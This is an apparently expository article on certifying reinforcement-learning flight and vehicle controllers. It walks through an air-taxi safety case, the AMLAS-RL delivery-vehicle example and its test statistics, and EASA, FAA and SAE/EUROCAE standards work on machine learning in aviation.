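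| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft flies approaches only within its operating domain | Wind and visibility limits, and a monitor that breaks off the approach outside them | Gusts between buildings that no instrument measures |
| The policy needs the filter on at most one approach in 100 | Counts from simulated and real approaches | A windier city than the one in the tests |
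| The filter fails on at most one in 30 million of those approaches | A proof of its braking rule and development assurance for its code | Situations that both the policy and the filter handle badly |
| The sensor error stays within the filter's allowance | Sensor tests and a second sensor of a different type | A reflection or fog that misleads both sensors |
| The network on the aircraft gives the same commands as the one in the tests | A comparison of outputs on the flight computer | Differences in rounding or timing |

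Only the second claim is a requirement on the learned part. Together with the third, it uses up the whole allowance of one in three billion, leaving nothing for sensor errors or approaches outside the operating domain. The engineers could halve the filter's permitted failures to one in 60 million and divide the freed half of the allowance among the remaining claims.

The operating domain also determines what the training has to cover. EASA asks for a separate operational design domain (ODD) for the part of the system that contains the network. According to Werner and colleagues, the ODD sets the conditions in which that part must work and guides the choice of development data. A policy gets its data from a simulator, so the air taxi's ODD would determine which winds, loads and sensor errors the simulator has to produce. If the ODD included gusts of 10 m/s and the simulator produced none above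 8 m/s, running more simulated approaches would not cover the missing gusts.

### AMLAS-RL and the delivery vehicle

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) gives a step-by-step method for building such an argument. The method, AMLAS-RL, adapts AMLAS, an earlier University of York method for supervised learning. In supervised learning, people can label each training example with the right answer, but a single action by a policy is rarely safe or unsafe in itself, so engineers have to judge whole sequences of actions.

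Their example is a simulated two-wheeled vehicle that delivers goods. It must reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and eight unsafe zones that could damage its load, all at random positions. The policy receives 48 range readings and sets the speed of each wheel. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per step. AMLAS-RL has six stages:

1. **Scoping.** A hazard analysis produces requirements for the whole vehicle. It must reach the goal before its energy runs out with a probability of at least 0.6, spend no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones, and collide with a probability of at most 0.1.
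2. **Requirements for the learned part.** Engineers translate the vehicle's requirements into requirements for the policy. Here they are identical because the policy has complete control of the vehicle.
3. **Data.** The simulator has to reproduce the real dynamics, cover the operating domain and match the real sensors. The developers write a plan for training and another for their own tests. An independent team writes a verification plan, which the developers do not see.
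4. **Learning.** The developers design the reward, train one or more policies and select the best.
5. **Verification.** The independent team tests the chosen policy, concentrating on situations that could be unsafe.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers test the policy inside the complete system and log the sequences of states that led to any failure.

Imrie and colleagues trained the policy for 500 episodes with fixed penalties of 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. They mention a CMDP as an alternative but did not use one. In the targeted tests, the vehicle started between 0.2 and 0.3 m from the obstacle.

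| Requirement | Developers' tests (1,000 runs) | Independent tests (500 runs) | Targeted tests (250 runs) | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in at least 60% of runs | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| At most 20 steps in unsafe zones (average shown) | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Collides in at most 10% of runs | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The policy passed the general tests but failed two of its three requirements when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues therefore advise going back to stage 3 instead of deploying it. This result favours the method because the developers' own tests had not revealed the problem.

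The evidence for the unsafe-zone requirement is weaker than the table suggests, because the requirement limits every mission but the test results are averaged. In 500 runs with an average of 15.51 steps in the zones, as many as 369 could have spent 21 steps there, one over the limit, if the others had spent none. A CMDP with a cost of 1 per unsafe step and a budget of 20 would not have helped, because it also limits only the average. The engineers would need to assign a cost of 1 to the 21st unsafe step of a mission and set the budget to the permitted probability of reaching that step, which the requirement does not state. The collision requirement, however, can be written directly as a CMDP with a cost of 1 per collision and a budget of 0.1.

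Neither the pass nor the failure on the 60 per cent success requirement is firm, because both rest on too few runs. A policy with a true success rate of 58 per cent would score 60.8 per cent or more in about one in nine sets of 500 runs. A policy with a true rate of exactly 60 per cent would score 57.6 per cent or less in about one in four sets of 250 runs. The collision result is much firmer, because 27 collisions in 500 runs support an upper limit of about 7 per cent on the collision rate, with 95 per cent confidence.

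For the model checking, the verification team ran 5,000 more simulations and condensed them into a finite model. Its states record the vehicle's progress, its energy and its distances from the obstacle and the unsafe zones, but not its speed or heading. A program calculated the probability of each outcome in this model. The result is a useful cross-check, but it can't reveal errors in the simulator that produced the data. None of the tests involved faulty range sensors, although aviation engineers routinely examine invalid inputs and degraded sensor data, according to Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*.

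Two of the published formulas contain errors that a safety case should catch. The reward formula subtracts a cost that is already negative, which would reward collisions. The formulas for model checking swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle. The low collision rate suggests that the program was correct, but an assessor would have to check the code that ran.

### Other proposals for reinforcement learning

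AMLAS-RL assumes the vehicle's safety requirements are correct, so engineers need another method to find hazards they have overlooked. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts an established hazard analysis to reinforcement learning. Engineers split the task into subtasks, look for control actions that could be unsafe in each, and work out how those actions could lead to a loss. They then change the training to prevent these scenarios and repeat the analysis until the policy meets all the safety criteria. The paper applies the method to a drone that navigates and lands by itself. For the air taxi, engineers using this method might notice that the crane is missing from the cost function before the policy learns a path past it.

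Imrie and colleagues also discuss a safety case by Sivakumar and others for a learned controller on the Quanser QCar, a physical test vehicle. It applies three stages of AMLAS to an existing controller. Building the argument after the controller is built is quicker, but the engineers may find that nobody recorded the evidence it needs. An earlier safety argument by Bragg and Habli, for systems that continue to learn in service, relies on continuous monitoring and on safe transitions when the system changes or fails.

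A policy is easier to assess when it is fixed. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, an assurance case study, describes an agent trained in simulation with a reward that includes keeping aircraft safely apart. During the trial, the agent receives live traffic data, but its policy stays fixed and it does not communicate directly with pilots.

### EASA's proposals

Europe is writing general rules before it approves many applications, which Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer call a "standards-first" approach in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal that responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. EASA (2026) described it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist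 people or work alongside them, and leaves reinforcement learning for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

The comment period for NPA 2025-07 ended in March 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had not responded to the comments by September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

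Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's concept paper on AI, published on 3 June 2026 and open for comments until 12 August, is the first issue to cover reinforcement learning (EASA, 2026). It also covers "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. Both apply to the air taxi, which uses a policy trained by reinforcement learning and flies without a pilot on board.

EASA's concept paper is not binding. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a guide to the opening chapters of Issue 03, explains the reasoning behind the paper. EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learned system, so it aims to limit and manage the remaining uncertainty. Engineers show that a network's output occurred within the declared operational design domain (ODD), instead of tracing the output to a requirement. The development process has two parts, one covering the data, scenarios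 and knowledge that shape the model and the other covering the version that runs on the aircraft.

The numbered objectives in EASA's guidance make this more concrete. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe several from Issue 02, which focuses on supervised learning before deployment, and *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* discusses those on verification. The last column applies them to the air taxi:

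| Objective | What the applicant must do | What this could mean for the air taxi |
|---|---|---|
| LM-02, LM-05 | Choose performance measures and test the model on independent data | Report reward and crossings separately, in scenarios that the developers have not seen |
| LM-03 | Identify the training environment, and qualify it if the safety argument relies on it | Put the simulator, the reward and the cost function under version control, and validate the simulator |
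| LM-04 | Give a numerical bound on how well the model generalises | Bound the crossing probability over the whole ODD |
| LM-06 | Show that converting the model for the aircraft does not degrade it | Compare the trained network with the version on the flight computer |
| LM-10, IMP-11 | Verify the model and its implementation against the requirements | Test the 10 m limit with the policy, aircraft and sensor in one loop |

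The generalisation objective is harder to meet with reinforcement learning because a policy's commands determine which states the aircraft reaches, whereas a network that recognises runways has no influence on which images it receives next. The thousands of decisions in one approach are therefore not independent tests. The engineers would have to state the bound for whole approaches, and retraining the policy would require a new bound.

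The severity of the hazard is a bigger obstacle. Development assurance levels depend on how serious a failure could be, with A for catastrophic effects, B for hazardous, C for major and D for minor. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept machine learning only below level B, and only if it uses supervised learning before deployment. Issue 03 would let a system that makes flying safer overall be assured at one level lower, but never where a failure could be catastrophic. The air taxi's policy could be assigned a level below B only if the authority classed a crossing as major or if another component prevented the worst outcomes.

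### The FAA's cases and the joint standard

In the United States, the FAA starts from individual applications. For a novel design, the FAA and the applicant use an issue paper to agree on suitable evidence, and general standards can follow later. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early example, a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its ODD, an account of the training data and process, and test results. The FAA then approved a way to show compliance for this function.

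The network is at level D because it only gives advice and the pilot decides. That makes it a weak precedent for a policy that flies a landing approach by itself, which could be three levels higher. But a manufacturer can use the issue paper to start without waiting for a general rule on reinforcement learning. The FAA's AI roadmap distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which continue to change. The first approvals will cover only learned systems, so a frozen policy would at least meet that condition.

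SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing an industry standard, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324, that could make the two approaches more alike. The draft in their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) covers only fixed models from supervised learning, up to level C. Reinforcement learning will not be covered before the second issue. At the time of the draft, the committee aimed to publish the first issue in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists a target date of 31 December 2026, and *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* still called the standard "forthcoming" in August.

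The draft does not settle whether a policy's mistakes are errors or failures. It treats a deployed model like a conventional program, as either correct or incorrect. But it also takes a "performance-based approach", in which a model can make some errors and still be safe if it meets a threshold. These views are consistent only if "correct" means that the model makes mistakes no more often than the threshold allows. For the air taxi's policy, the question would then again be how to measure a crossing rate.

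The rules for road vehicles have a similar gap. Imrie and colleagues cite an analysis by Salay and others that proposed changes to ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, to accommodate machine learning. They also describe work by Burton and others that uses contracts, in which a component guarantees a safety property as long as stated assumptions hold. Under such a contract, the air taxi's policy might guarantee few filter interventions in winds below a certain speed, and another component would have to ensure that the aircraft lands only in such winds.

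### Where the safety requirement should sit

Engineers disagree about whether a safety requirement can be assigned to a learned policy. The alternative is to treat the policy as untrusted and assign the requirement to a conventional component around it, such as a safety filter.

The case for treating the policy as untrusted depends on the verification methods available. A requirement that the policy need the filter on at most one approach in 100 is easy to test. If the true rate is half that, about 3,000 approaches, or 1,000 flight hours, are enough to confirm it. Directly confirming that catastrophic failures stay within the allowed rate would take nine billion approaches. Development assurance is also much easier for a short filter program than for a neural network. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, calls "black box" systems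 unsuitable if nobody can understand or track their decisions.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* is an extreme case of this idea. It compresses two simplified collision avoidance tables into neural networks and pairs each network with a smaller table of every input for which its advice is wrong. In flight, the system checks the small table first and uses the network only if the input is not there. The networks reproduced 99.65 per cent of one table and 97.77 per cent of the other. Together with their small tables, they take up 4.8 and 223 MiB, compared with 4 GiB for a full table. Even a poor network would be safe in this design, because its errors would only make the small table larger. But the design depends on checking every input on the grid against the original table, and a landing policy has no such table.

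The argument for giving the requirement to the policy is that safety depends on the whole flight. A filter prevents only the hazards its designers defined. Imrie and colleagues give the example of a delivery vehicle that learns to drive everywhere in reverse, which breaks none of its three requirements but could damage its load. The policy also chooses the route, so it has to avoid situations where the filter has no good command left. AMLAS-RL therefore gives the vehicle's requirements to the policy and keeps a shield as a remedy if deployment tests fail.

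EASA's guidance also limits how much a filter can relax the requirements on a network. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that an applicant can't claim a lower assurance level for a network merely because it is part of a larger system. The applicant would have to show that the filter prevents the catastrophe, using its own sensor and computer where necessary.

Under the FAA's rule on single failures, neither the policy nor the filter may be the air taxi's only protection against a catastrophe, which excludes the extreme form of both positions. The applicant would need either two independent protections around the policy or a requirement that the policy itself can meet, such as a limit on how often it needs the filter. No authority has yet said how much credit it would give for such a limit.
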